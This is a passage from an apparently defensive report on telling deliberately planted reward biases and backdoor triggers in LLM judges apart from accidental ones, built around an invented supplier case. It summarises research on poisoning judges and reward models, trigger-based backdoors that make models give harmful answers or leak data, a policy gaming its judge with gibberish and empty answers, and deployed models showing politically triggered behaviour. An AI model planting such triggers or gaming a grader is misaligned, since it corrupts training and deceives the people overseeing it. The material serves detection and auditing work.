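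Diluting the harmful training examples didn't remove the loyalty. They made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the training data in three more versions of the 7-billion model. These models still showed the loyalty in 55.5% to 64.5% of the relevant conversations, and no method found it in more than 3.3% of attempts, even with the politician's name. But the researchers diluted the examples by adding harmless data, so each model still saw about the same number of them. The experiment doesn't show that fewer would have been enough.

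Inspecting the training data worked better. At each fraction, a language model rated how concerning 100 random conversations were. Harmful examples made up five of the seven conversations with the highest rating at the first fraction, three of five at the second and one of three at the third. These numbers are very small, and conversations that encourage political violence are easy to recognize as harmful. The same monitor would have little basis for giving a high rating to a recommendation to order printer paper from Norvane.

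These models learned from examples rather than from a judge's scores, so the experiment can't show how easily someone could create a loyalty through a grader. A lab with a suspect grader also has a big advantage over these auditors, because it can score any answer directly without having to get the policy to reveal anything. But searching is still hard without a particular target in mind. Trying 21 suppliers under 50 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take an auditor 21,000 conversations.

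This test also needs a comparison with an untrained model. When the researchers gave an automated auditor both the politician's name and the conditions, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model produced loyal-looking behavior in 40% of runs, compared with 70% for the untrained version. Without the untrained result, an auditor might have taken the 40% as proof of loyalty.

Substituting other politicians was more informative. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the five prompting methods found evidence of loyalty to the real beneficiary in 18% of attempts, compared with 4% to 8% for the four substitutes. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, since there were only 50 attempts for the real beneficiary.

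The study also shows why matched names need to be chosen carefully. The main training data included examples in which the model refused to help other politicians. A version trained without any refusals showed the loyalty in 19% of conversations about other politicians, mostly those who resembled the intended one. It showed the loyalty in nine of 17 conversations about one of them and in none of 11 about another.

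If the judge in the Norvane case rewards a trait that similar suppliers share, the closest matches will gain points too, and Norvane will stand out less. The lab should therefore include some suppliers that differ from Norvane in size, country or type of goods. If the gain in points shrinks steadily as suppliers become less like Norvane, the reward may favor a whole category of supplier, which would make it less likely that someone planted the behavior to benefit one company.

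### Specific targets without a known plan

Two cases from deployed models show that a behavior can be very specific without clear evidence that anyone intended it. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), by the security firm CrowdStrike, describes tests of DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and added short, unrelated phrases to the system prompt. With no added phrase, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When the phrase said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure.

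CrowdStrike writes that it can't determine why phrases on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive caused trouble. It doubts that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, although the subjects could point to a motive. It suggests that the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behavior produces bad behavior elsewhere. Training the model to follow the government's political line might have given these words negative associations, which then affected its code. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

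The size of the effect is also uncertain. CrowdStrike tried 121 wordings with 250 responses each. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 responses, the difference between 19% and 27.2% is about 2.2 standard errors, and one or two of the 121 wordings would show an increase that large by chance. Comparing responses to the same tasks should make the test somewhat more sensitive than this rough calculation suggests. Several related phrases with the same effect are also better evidence than any one of them alone.

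A language model judged how secure the code was, and CrowdStrike doesn't report whether the code given to the judge contained words such as "Tibet". If it did, part of the effect might have come from the judge. CrowdStrike checked the judge against a person's ratings of 85 responses and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, but doesn't say whether the errors clustered around the sensitive phrases. A substitution test could easily settle whether the judge contributed to the effect by replacing the place names in finished code and having the judge score it again.

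Adding context can also change a task without anyone noticing. In *SecDrift*, Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran (2026) asked models to write code for industries such as energy and healthcare. Security tools flagged 11.4% of that code, compared with 14.0% for neutral prompts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the industry prompts also left out the exact function definition and worked example, and changed the required operation in three of the nine tasks. When the researchers changed only the terminology, the rate was 13.2%. For two industries included as placebos, online shopping and online education, it was 10.5%.

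That study found no sign that any particular industry mattered. It isn't a replication of CrowdStrike's work, since it didn't test political terms, and DeepSeek-R1 produced code for only 43% of its prompts. CrowdStrike's short phrases also changed the task much less than the industry prompts did. But the placebo industries, like Norvane's 20 rivals, showed what effect any added context would have.

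The other case had an even more obvious beneficiary, Elon Musk. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from his company xAI, sometimes looked up his opinions before answering. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel." According to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025), 54 of the 64 citations in another user's test referred to Musk's views. The model also looked up Musk's views on other controversial subjects, such as abortion, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*.

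The behavior favored Musk's views, appeared mostly on controversial topics, and came from a model made by a company he owned, which suggests that someone arranged it. However, Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt, which included an instruction to consult sources from all sides. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, the model ran several general searches and wrote a long comparison. In another user's test, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine."

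Willison guessed that, because Musk owned xAI, the model looked up his views when someone asked for its own opinion. A few days later, xAI similarly said that the model reasoned that it had no opinions and then searched for what the company or Musk had said. The company added an instruction for the model to base its answers on independent analysis.

The explanation is plausible, and the effect of changing "you" to "one" supports it. But xAI had an obvious interest in giving an innocent explanation, and a clean system prompt can't rule out a reward for agreeing with Musk during training. The new instruction could have suppressed the behavior whatever its cause. An outsider would need the training records to be more certain.

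### From benefit to intent

Every supplier profits when a model recommends it, so Norvane's profit from the reward doesn't show that someone arranged it. Once the lab knows that the reward favors a supplier, it learns nothing more from the fact that this supplier benefits. Even a bias toward long answers has a beneficiary, since a company that charges for each token earns more when its model writes more.

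A connection between the beneficiary and someone who could have altered the grader is better evidence of planting. Suppose only one of the 21 suppliers has a business connection to the vendor. If an accident were equally likely to favor any supplier, it would have a 1/21 chance of favoring the connected one. Suppose also that the lab would find such a connection in 60% of planted cases. Finding that the favored supplier is the connected one would then be 12.6 times as likely if the behavior was planted as if it was accidental (0.6 × 21).

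If seven of the 21 suppliers have such connections, the same finding is only 1.8 times as likely if someone planted the behavior as if no one did. The lab therefore has to look for connections to all 21 suppliers. An investigator who checks only Norvane may well find a former employee or a shared investor and give it too much weight, because the other suppliers might have similar connections.

Rubric writers and judges are also more likely to favor large suppliers by accident, because these companies tend to publish more detailed catalogs and appear more often in the text that language models learn from. Large suppliers tend to have more business connections too. If Norvane is the largest supplier in the group, an accidental reward for it and a connection between it and the vendor would both be less surprising.

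Some connections also cause innocent preferences. The rubric writer's ten years of buying from Norvane could explain why the rubric favors the company. Suppose half of all innocent rewards for a single supplier came from the writer's familiarity with it, and the other half fell on suppliers at random. Even if only one supplier in 21 had a connection by chance, about 52% of the innocent cases would involve one. A connection would then be only about 1.1 times as likely in planted cases as in innocent ones, so finding one would barely change the odds of a plant.

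The kind of connection the writer has to Norvane therefore matters. Past experience with Norvane could easily have shaped the writer's idea of a good answer. A current commission on Norvane's sales would be much harder to dismiss, particularly if the writer had hidden it from the vendor and the lab.

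## Testing whether the reward depends on a trigger

A judge might favor Norvane in every task or only in some, such as those where the buyer is a public body. The substitution test averages over tasks, so it can give the same result in both cases. Someone planting a reward has good reason to make it conditional, because a judge that behaves normally on most tasks will pass most checks. But conditions also arise without secrecy, as when OpenAI rewarded playful language only under its Nerdy personality. The lab therefore has to find the condition and then work out how it arose.

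### The four-cell test

A reward is conditional if the uplift of a behavior depends on some other feature of what the judge reads. That other feature is the trigger. To measure the dependence, the lab needs four average scores, with and without the behavior and with and without the trigger:

interaction = (score with the behavior − score without it, trigger present) − (score with the behavior − score without it, trigger absent)

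In the invented case, someone at the lab notices that many of the Norvane answers went to schools and city councils. The lab takes 200 tasks and writes two versions of each, one with a public-sector buyer and one with a private company, keeping the goods, quantities and budget the same. For each version, the judge scores a recommendation that names Norvane and the same recommendation with "the supplier" in place of the name. The table shows two possible results on the ten-point scale.

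| Buyer in the task | Conditional reward: "Norvane" | Conditional reward: "the supplier" | Diffuse bias: "Norvane" | Diffuse bias: "the supplier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-sector | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 | 6.1 |
| Private | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7.3 | 6.2 |

With the conditional reward, the interaction is (8.6 − 6.1) − (6.3 − 6.2) = 2.4 points. With the diffuse bias, it is (7.4 − 6.1) − (7.3 − 6.2) = 0.2 points. If half of the tasks have a public-sector buyer, the average uplift is 1.3 points with the conditional reward and 1.2 with the diffuse bias, so a lab that looked only at averages would hardly notice the difference.

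An interaction is noisier than a simple uplift because it combines four averages instead of two. If the scores in each cell have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 200 independent scores per cell give the interaction a standard error of about 0.21. At that sample size, chance could easily produce an interaction of 0.2, but not one of 2.4. With only 20 scores per cell, the standard error would be 0.67. Testing many triggers also produces false alarms. With 200 scores per cell, about one of 50 triggers with no real effect would show an interaction above 0.42 by chance.

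The scale's upper limit can also create an interaction. If answers to private buyers already averaged 9.5 without the name, naming Norvane could raise their scores by at most half a point, and a judge that rewarded the name everywhere would seem to reward it only for public buyers. In the table, every score without the name is close to 6, so scores in both rows have plenty of room to rise.

The lab should repeat the test with other suppliers and other features of the buyer. If rival names also gain an extra 2.4 points with public buyers, the judge may reward naming any supplier in those tasks. If the buyer's country or industry often produces interactions of one or two points, an interaction of 2.4 for public buyers is less remarkable.

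The policy needs a separate test, because its behavior and its reward can depend on different things. Suppose it recommended Norvane to 12% of both public and private buyers before training, and to 48% of public buyers and 14% of private ones afterward. The policy would then have learned the condition. If it instead recommended Norvane to 31% of each group, which is the same overall rate when the groups are equal in size, the preference would have spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it, as the creature words did. In that case, a lab that tested only the policy would see no sign of the judge's trigger.

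### Follow-up checks

A large interaction shows that changing the buyer matters, but the trigger may be something that usually comes with a public buyer. To test whether a public buyer is necessary, the lab can look for tasks without one in which Norvane still gains. If the uplift is just as large for private hospitals, the judge might be responding to the formal wording of institutional orders.

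To test whether a public buyer is enough to trigger the reward, the lab can add one to tasks from a different source. If Norvane gains in only a third of them, the reward probably depends on a second condition, such as a minimum order size.

Testing near variants of the trigger helps show how precise it is. One of the planted triggers in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) was "Deployment mode:", and the researchers also trained the model to answer honestly after decoys that shared part of the trigger, such as "Testing mode:" and "Deployment phase:". They also compared pairs of honest models to see what differences appear without a trigger. The Norvane lab could try "city council," "public library," "state university" and "publicly traded company." The last resembles "public-sector buyer" in wording but has a different meaning, so if it works as well as "public library,"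 the judge is probably reacting to the wording.

The lab also needs to know whether the condition is relevant to the task. It should ask someone who knows purchasing and hasn't seen the scores whether public buyers need different advice. That person might explain that public bodies often have to document delivery terms in a tender. A criterion that requires exact terms only when the buyer is public would then make sense. It could also produce the whole interaction, because the judge can confirm such terms only in Norvane's catalog entry.

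### What planted triggers have achieved

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted triggers in the judge model itself. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, to score answers from 1 to 5, using training data in which they had tampered with some examples. They then had it score a second model's answers to 80 questions, having trained that model to put the trigger in every answer. When they controlled the inputs, the scores and the choice of examples, tampering with 1% of the examples raised the second model's average score from 1.4 to 4.6. The judge gave it the top score 81.2% of the time.

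To imitate someone who only labels training data and so has less control, the researchers changed the inputs and scores of a random 10% of the examples. A rare word then raised the average score from 1.35 to 2.96, and a distinctive writing style raised it from 2.38 to 4.62. The style trigger also lowered the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers from 42.5% to 23.8%. When the researchers couldn't change the scores, as with text that an attacker posts on the web, the rare word still raised the average from 1.31 to 2.33, but the style and sentence-structure triggers did not.

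Most of these triggers were in the answers, so for a policy in training, producing one would be a behavior with a very large uplift. A policy would almost never write a meaningless rare word on its own, so it would have little chance to learn that trigger, but it might well happen to use a writing style that acts as a trigger.

Tong and colleagues also tried putting the trigger in the instruction, which raised the average score to 3.81, and in the rubric, which raised it to 4.44. But under GRPO, a policy learns nothing from a trigger that raises the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount. It would learn to prefer Norvane from the trigger only if the trigger raised the scores of Norvane answers more than those of other answers, which would show up as an interaction. *BadJudge* measured judges' scores, not policies trained on them, so it doesn't show how much of the effect a policy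 would learn.

In an earlier attack, from 2023, Rando and Tramèr tampered with the human feedback used to train a reward model. The language model trained on the reward model's scores gave harmful answers when a prompt contained the word "SUDO." Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *GREAT* that attacks of this kind have needed as little as 1% to 5% poisoned data.

More recently, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, poisoned the training data without changing the grader, a fixed rule that checks the final answer to a problem in mathematics, science or programming. They added 200 prompts containing a trigger, about 2% of the data, on which the model tended to earn the reward only if it also complied with a harmful request. They tested five models on the three subjects. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave harmful answers 60.5% to 76.3% of the time, compared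 with 10.7% to 25.8% for models trained on clean data. Without the trigger, the two groups were about equally safe. They also did about equally well on general benchmarks.

The condition was in the tasks, and the rule checked the answers correctly throughout, so a four-cell test on edited answers would have found nothing wrong with the rule. If the Norvane judge passes the test but the policy still favors Norvane only for public buyers, the lab should check the task files for what a successful answer to a public buyer had to contain.

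Dutta and colleagues used anger, rather than an odd word, as a planted trigger. They had GPT-4.1 write more than 5,000 angry passages, varying the situation, tone and style. They then paired a selection of these with violent requests in preference data, which records which of two answers is better. They wanted the model to give harmful answers whenever a violent request came with anger of any kind. The attack carried over to angry passages outside the training data much better than attacks with fixed triggers did. The training used preference pairs without a judge, but it shows that someone can plant a trigger as broad and natural as a mood. So "the buyer is a public body" is not a less plausible planted trigger just because it is an ordinary feature of a purchasing task.

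Words other than the chosen trigger can also set off a planted behavior. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), words other than the planted ones set off the harmful behavior, and the position of the trigger in the prompt made little difference. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports that in image generators, most fragments of a trigger, and most words close to it in the model's internal representation, also produced the planted behavior. The behavior the Norvane lab is testing could therefore still be planted even if several related phrases set it off.

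### Triggers that nobody planted

The main objection is that models trained on clean data have triggers too. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. They make the case with image classifiers, which label pictures as, for example, "cat" or "horse".

In one example, some of the cat pictures in a large training set had hats pasted onto them. The labels stayed correct, and a cat in a hat is plausible. But the trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever someone added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger, yet the poisoned data looks the same as ordinary data would if people liked to photograph their cats in hats, so a detector that flagged the poisoned pictures would also have to flag genuine pictures of cats in hats.

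The other example needs no tampering. Because of the pictures labeled "tennis ball" in the same image collection, adding a small tennis ball to a different picture can make a model answer "tennis ball." Anyone could exploit this, and it would count as a backdoor by most definitions.

The argument is quite strong because it covers every method that examines only the data or the model. Khaddaj and colleagues review existing defenses and find a hidden assumption in each. Some defenses assume that poisoned examples look different inside the model. Others assume that triggers are small, that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones, or that the common features in the clean data are enough for good accuracy. An attacker who knows the assumption can often choose a trigger that violates it, as the hat violates the assumption that triggers are small.

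They then adopt an assumption of their own, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be the model's average output on examples with a feature, when exactly k other examples with that feature were in its training data. The output here measures how confidently the model gives the label in the dataset. Then

strength at k = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature is strong if adding one more example of it changes the model a lot. The reasoning is that a planted trigger has to be strong to work. Any stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defender would have at least as much reason to worry about it.

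Khaddaj and colleagues tested this in eight attack settings on a standard set of small images, training 100,000 models per setting on random parts of the data. In seven settings, the estimated strength separated poisoned from clean examples almost perfectly. In the eighth it did little better than chance, because there were so many poisoned examples that adding more no longer changed the model. Training on smaller parts of the data fixed this. When the researchers removed the examples their detection method ranked highest and retrained, accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from as low as 10.7% to between 83% and 85% in all eight settings.

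This method is a good defense against attacks, but it can't establish intent, because it would flag the strongest feature even in a dataset that nobody had touched. The Norvane lab could do the equivalent by ranking many conditions by their interactions. If "public-sector buyer" came out on top, it would be the condition most worth removing, regardless of who was responsible for it.

But the objection applies only to someone who has the data and doesn't know how it was produced. The lab knows what it ordered, can ask a purchasing expert what public buyers need, and can find out who wrote the rubric. These are assumptions in Khaddaj and colleagues' sense, and some are fairly safe.

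### How common natural triggers are

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *EX-RAY*, looked at models from TrojAI, a detection contest run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. One round had 552 clean image classifiers and 552 with planted triggers. Up to 40% of the clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones, many of them caused by similarities between classes. For example, two of the road sign classes in one clean model were blue octagons with different symbols in the middle, and the "trigger" that a scanner found was a small patch resembling one of the symbols.

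Suppose a scanner has found a patch that makes the model mistake sign A for sign B. The EX-RAY method finds the smallest set of internal features that, when swapped between ordinary pictures of A and ordinary pictures of B, also swaps the model's answers in both directions. It then does the same for pictures of A with and without the patch. If the two sets overlap heavily, the patch works by imitating a real difference between the signs, and EX-RAY classifies it as natural. If they have little in common, EX-RAY classifies it as planted.

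For one type of planted trigger, a colored polygon, 276 models had the trigger and 552 were clean. The table shows how many of each the scanner flagged.

| Method | Planted models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 254 of 276 (92%) | 218 of 552 (39%) |
| Scanner with EX-RAY | 198 of 276 (72%) | 19 of 552 (3%) |

By these figures, the scanner alone was about 2.3 times as likely to flag a planted model as a clean one, and adding EX-RAY raised this to about 21 times. But EX-RAY also cleared 56 planted models that the scanner had correctly flagged. In one of them, the planted trigger was a red polygon, and the two classes already differed in whether their borders were red or white. EX-RAY classified the trigger as natural because it resembled this real difference.

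Someone who knew about the method could do this deliberately. Liu and colleagues tried an attack that made the model internally represent pictures with the trigger like pictures of the target class. EX-RAY then had to flag up to 65% of the clean models to keep catching the planted model. At that strength, the attack also lowered the planted model's accuracy from 89% to 82%.

Natural triggers exist in text models too. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 of them in 56 models from the internet, where scanners designed for planted triggers found at most 65. In one model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reversed the classification of 90% of the test reviews. The model may just have learned an association with rotten tomatoes, but an investigator who found the same behavior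 in a grader would probably suspect a secret code word.

### What carries over to judges

The argument about indistinguishability should also apply to judges, since a judge learns associations from data that nobody can fully describe. The error rates are unlikely to apply, because they come from classifiers with a short list of possible answers, while a judge reads free text and can respond to a tone or a topic. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that methods often fail to carry over from images to language, and that the problem is unsolved for large language models, where triggers can be abstract concepts or conversational context.

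Zhao and colleagues gave judges near-empty answers and found that acceptance depended heavily on the exact string. On one multi-subject question set, GPT-4o accepted "Solution" as a correct answer 22.2% of the time, but its Chinese equivalent 11.1% of the time, the Spanish one 0.9% and the Japanese one 0.3%. A test of near variants would therefore have found a sharp trigger in a judge that nobody had tampered with.

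Training can also lead a policy to write strings that look like codes. In one run by Li and colleagues, the policy was writing gibberish by step 167, and the judge approved it after making up a final answer that the text didn't contain. Two steps later, the policy began submitting empty answers, which the judge also approved. Someone who saw the gibberish without the training history might easily mistake it for a planted password.

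Tests on language models themselves give mixed results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack detected 36 of 41 models with planted triggers and fixed outputs, with no false alarms among 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The scanner relies on models repeating memorized poisoned examples, and it may miss triggers that depend on context. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a trigger defined by meaning, an obsession with a fictional franchise, and found that only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to it.

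Another scanner, in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), identified all three planted models in a blind test of eight but marked all five clean ones as suspicious, in some cases because they handled special tokens oddly. Eight models are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the result does show that a lab shouldn't accuse anyone because a judge was marked "suspicious" in a scan.

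Looking inside the model, as EX-RAY does, may be less informative for language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with planted triggers that made them switch languages. They compared the ten attention heads (small components that move information between words) most involved in processing the trigger with the ten that normally encode the output language. The reported overlap works out to between three and six shared heads. Because the planted triggers worked partly through components the models already used, a test that treats overlap as evidence against a planted trigger could miss them.

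In similar experiments, *LLM Forensics* (2026) found internal features that separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features didn't necessarily control the behavior. If the Norvane lab finds that its judge represents "public-sector buyer" internally, that shows only that the judge distinguishes city councils from companies, not that the distinction affects the reward.

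The idea behind EX-RAY is still useful without access to the judge's internals. To test whether the trigger works through a real difference between public and private purchasing, the lab could write some tasks in which a private company has the same tender rules and document requirements as a city council, and others in which a city council has none of these requirements. If Norvane gets extra points when the requirements are present, whoever the buyer is, the judge is responding to something that could matter to a buyer. If Norvane gets them when the words "city council" appear, even when nothing else about the order is different, the task doesn't explain them. Similarly, *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) notes that a search for triggers has to exclude words with a strong natural connection to the response, such as, in this case, the name of a product that only Norvane makes.

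### Which findings favor a plant

Finding that the reward depends on a trigger is very weak evidence either way about whether the behavior was planted. Honest rubrics also contain many conditions, because good advice depends on who is asking. Finding that the trigger is made of ordinary words or works across many phrasings doesn't help either, since both can be true of planted and natural triggers. A trigger with a sensible connection to the task slightly favors accident, because an honest rubric writer would produce one, but it doesn't rule out planting, because a careful planter would choose one too. Failing to find a trigger means little unless the lab has tried a wide range of conditions.

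An arbitrary trigger is better evidence of a plant if it changes the reward for one particular behavior. The strings that sometimes fooled GPT-4o didn't favor any particular answer or company. An accident would have to both produce a meaningless condition and attach it to one company's name, and each is unlikely. Sharpness then adds evidence, because if one exact phrase raises Norvane's score and its synonyms don't, it is harder to argue that the judge is responding to the buyer's needs.

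Suppose the lab found that Norvane gained 2.5 points only when the order number began with "PS-4," and that "PS-3" and "PS-5" had no effect. No purchasing expert could give a reason for that. The lab would still need to check one innocent explanation, that the judge was trained on records in which every "PS-4" order came from a client that bought from Norvane. If it wasn't, the effect would be very unlikely to be an accident.

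The lab could then search the rubric, the prompt template and the scoring code for the condition. If it is there, the lab can try to find out who wrote it. Otherwise, the condition is probably in the judge model, where a vendor who supplied only tasks and rubrics could not have put it.

The trigger in the Norvane case is much weaker evidence of a plant. Public buyers plausibly need exact delivery terms, and a rubric writer who knew that could have produced the 2.4-point interaction. If Norvane's advantage disappeared once private buyers had the same requirements, the lab would have learned from the four-cell test where the reward applies, but the probability of a plant would have hardly changed.

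## Comparing vendors and judges, and reading the edit records

Testing for a target and a trigger can show what the lab's grader rewards and under which conditions, but not which part of the grader is responsible. Norvane's 1.1-point advantage over a typical rival could come from the vendor's rubric, the vendor's tasks or the judge model, and different people control each. To narrow down the source, the lab can combine several vendors' material with several judges. It can then read the edit history of the part it suspects, which is usually the most direct evidence of what somebody intended.

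### The crossed design

The lab collects purchasing tasks and rubrics from several vendors and saves a fixed set of answers to each vendor's tasks. Several judge models then score those answers, and the lab repeats the substitution test for every combination of vendor and judge. The invented case has three vendors and three judges. Each cell shows Norvane's uplift minus the median uplift of the matched names, in points on the ten-point scale.

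| Tasks and rubric | Training judge | Second judge | Third judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vendor | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Second vendor | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Third vendor | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

Norvane gains about a point with the original vendor's material, whichever judge applies it, and almost nothing with the other vendors' material, so the cause is probably in the original vendor's rubric or tasks.

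| Where Norvane gains | Where to look first |
|---|---|
| One vendor's row, under every judge | That vendor's rubric or tasks |
| One judge's column, with every vendor | A bias in that judge model |
| A single cell | An interaction between one vendor's material and one judge |
| Every cell | A shared template, contractor or data source, a bias that the judges share, or the policy that wrote the answers |

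The policy can affect every cell because the lab will usually test answers from its own trained model. If that model learned to build its arguments around Norvane's strengths, the same arguments may read oddly with another vendor's name in them. Adding answers from an unrelated model would show whether this is happening.

Averages can hide a single-cell pattern. If the original vendor's material and the training judge gave 1.1 together and the other eight cells were zero, the vendor's average and the judge's average would both be 0.37, and each would look partly responsible. The lab can separate the joint effect with

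interaction of a cell = cell − row average − column average + overall average

The result would be 0.49 in that case, but it is only 0.07 for the same cell in the Norvane grid.

A zero in another vendor's row means little if that vendor's tasks never offered Norvane as a choice. The lab should therefore run the grid twice, once with the tasks as delivered and once after adding the same supplier entries to all of them.

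The lab should also compare uplifts, not raw scores, because some judges are much more generous than others, and a constant offset cancels out of an uplift. *CyclicJudge* (2026) compared five judges and found that differences in their overall generosity accounted for more than 94% of the variance in scores on a chatbot benchmark at the default settings.

Judges that are about equally accurate can still make different kinds of errors. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models decide whether answers to difficult exam questions were correct. Accuracy averaged 96.5%, but the share of errors that were too lenient changed by up to 56.1 percentage points when the researchers switched models.

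All the judges need to score the same saved answers. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that a trained model's rubric score rose by 0.039 with the judge used in training, but by only 0.023 with a second judge. The second judge scored newly generated answers, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the judge and how much from the answers.

### Flaws in one pairing or one rubric

Interactions are common without any tampering, so if Norvane had gained only in a single cell, that alone would not have shown that someone had tuned the rubric to one judge. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, tried nine ways of prompting four open judges and collected more than a million scores. The choice of judge explained 8.7% of the variance, the prompting method 1.2%, and the interaction between them 5.6%. On mathematics problems, the interaction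 explained more of the variance than the choice of judge did (29.7% against 22.2%).

The same change could even have opposite effects on different models. Translating the judge's instructions into the language of the text raised one model's average score by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered another's by 0.32. The first model had scored unusually low with the basic prompt, which accounts for some of the interaction. The researchers kept the rubric fixed for each type of task, so they measured how judges interact with prompts, not rubrics. Judges probably interact with rubrics too, since a rubric is part of what the judge reads.

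There is less evidence about flaws that follow a rubric from judge to judge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the rubric text alone, without the answer, predicted judges' verdicts better than chance. That could happen simply because some criteria are harder to meet. A planted rubric can also affect several judges, as the edited rubrics of Ding and colleagues did, so finding the same flaw across judges that use one rubric doesn't show whether it was planted or accidental.

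### How often models make the same mistakes

The three judges in Norvane's row agree, but the less independent they are, the weaker that evidence is. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. On another set, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

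Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Models would be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than if they chose at random, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models agree on an answer that counts as wrong. But these explanations make little difference to the Norvane lab, which needs to know whether a second judge is likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

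Later studies measured this for judges directly. They convert the correlation between judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers. They used five small open models with two prompts each and, separately, three leading commercial models.

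| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, but differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the panel's overall shortfall in accuracy on this dataset.

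Hossain and colleagues tested three leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Using judges from different companies didn't help much. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. The researchers couldn't identify the cause.

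The Norvane lab should therefore include at least one small open model in its grid, even though such models were right only about two-thirds of the time in that study. Three leading models alone may give it little more than one independent opinion. None of these studies measured whether judges share a preference for a particular company, so the exact figures may not apply here.

### When several vendors have the same flaw

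If the second and third vendors' rows had also shown an advantage of about a point, one could argue that a plant was unlikely, because a planter would have had to corrupt three firms. One could also argue that an accident was unlikely, because three separate accidents would probably have favored different suppliers. Both arguments assume that the vendors created their graders independently.

An honest mistake could have spread to all three from a shared source. They might have used the same language model to draft their rubrics, in which case a preference in that model could appear in all of them. They might also have hired the same contractor, copied the same public template, or bought supplier catalogs from the same data company.

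The same connections would let one person plant a reward everywhere. In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan hid a backdoor in XZ Utils, a small data-compression library. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), nearly 30,000 packages for Debian and Ubuntu Linux used the library. An investigator who found the same flaw in several products containing the library would have been wrong to infer several accidents or several attackers.

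AI training has similar weak points. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that learn from recordings of another agent's work. The researchers showed that someone who controls a web page or tool the recorded agent uses can plant a behavior without access to the training data. Across the routes they tested, a small number of poisoned recordings made agents leak confidential information more than 80% of the time when a trigger was present. They warn that one compromised pipeline or base model could affect thousands of deployed systems.

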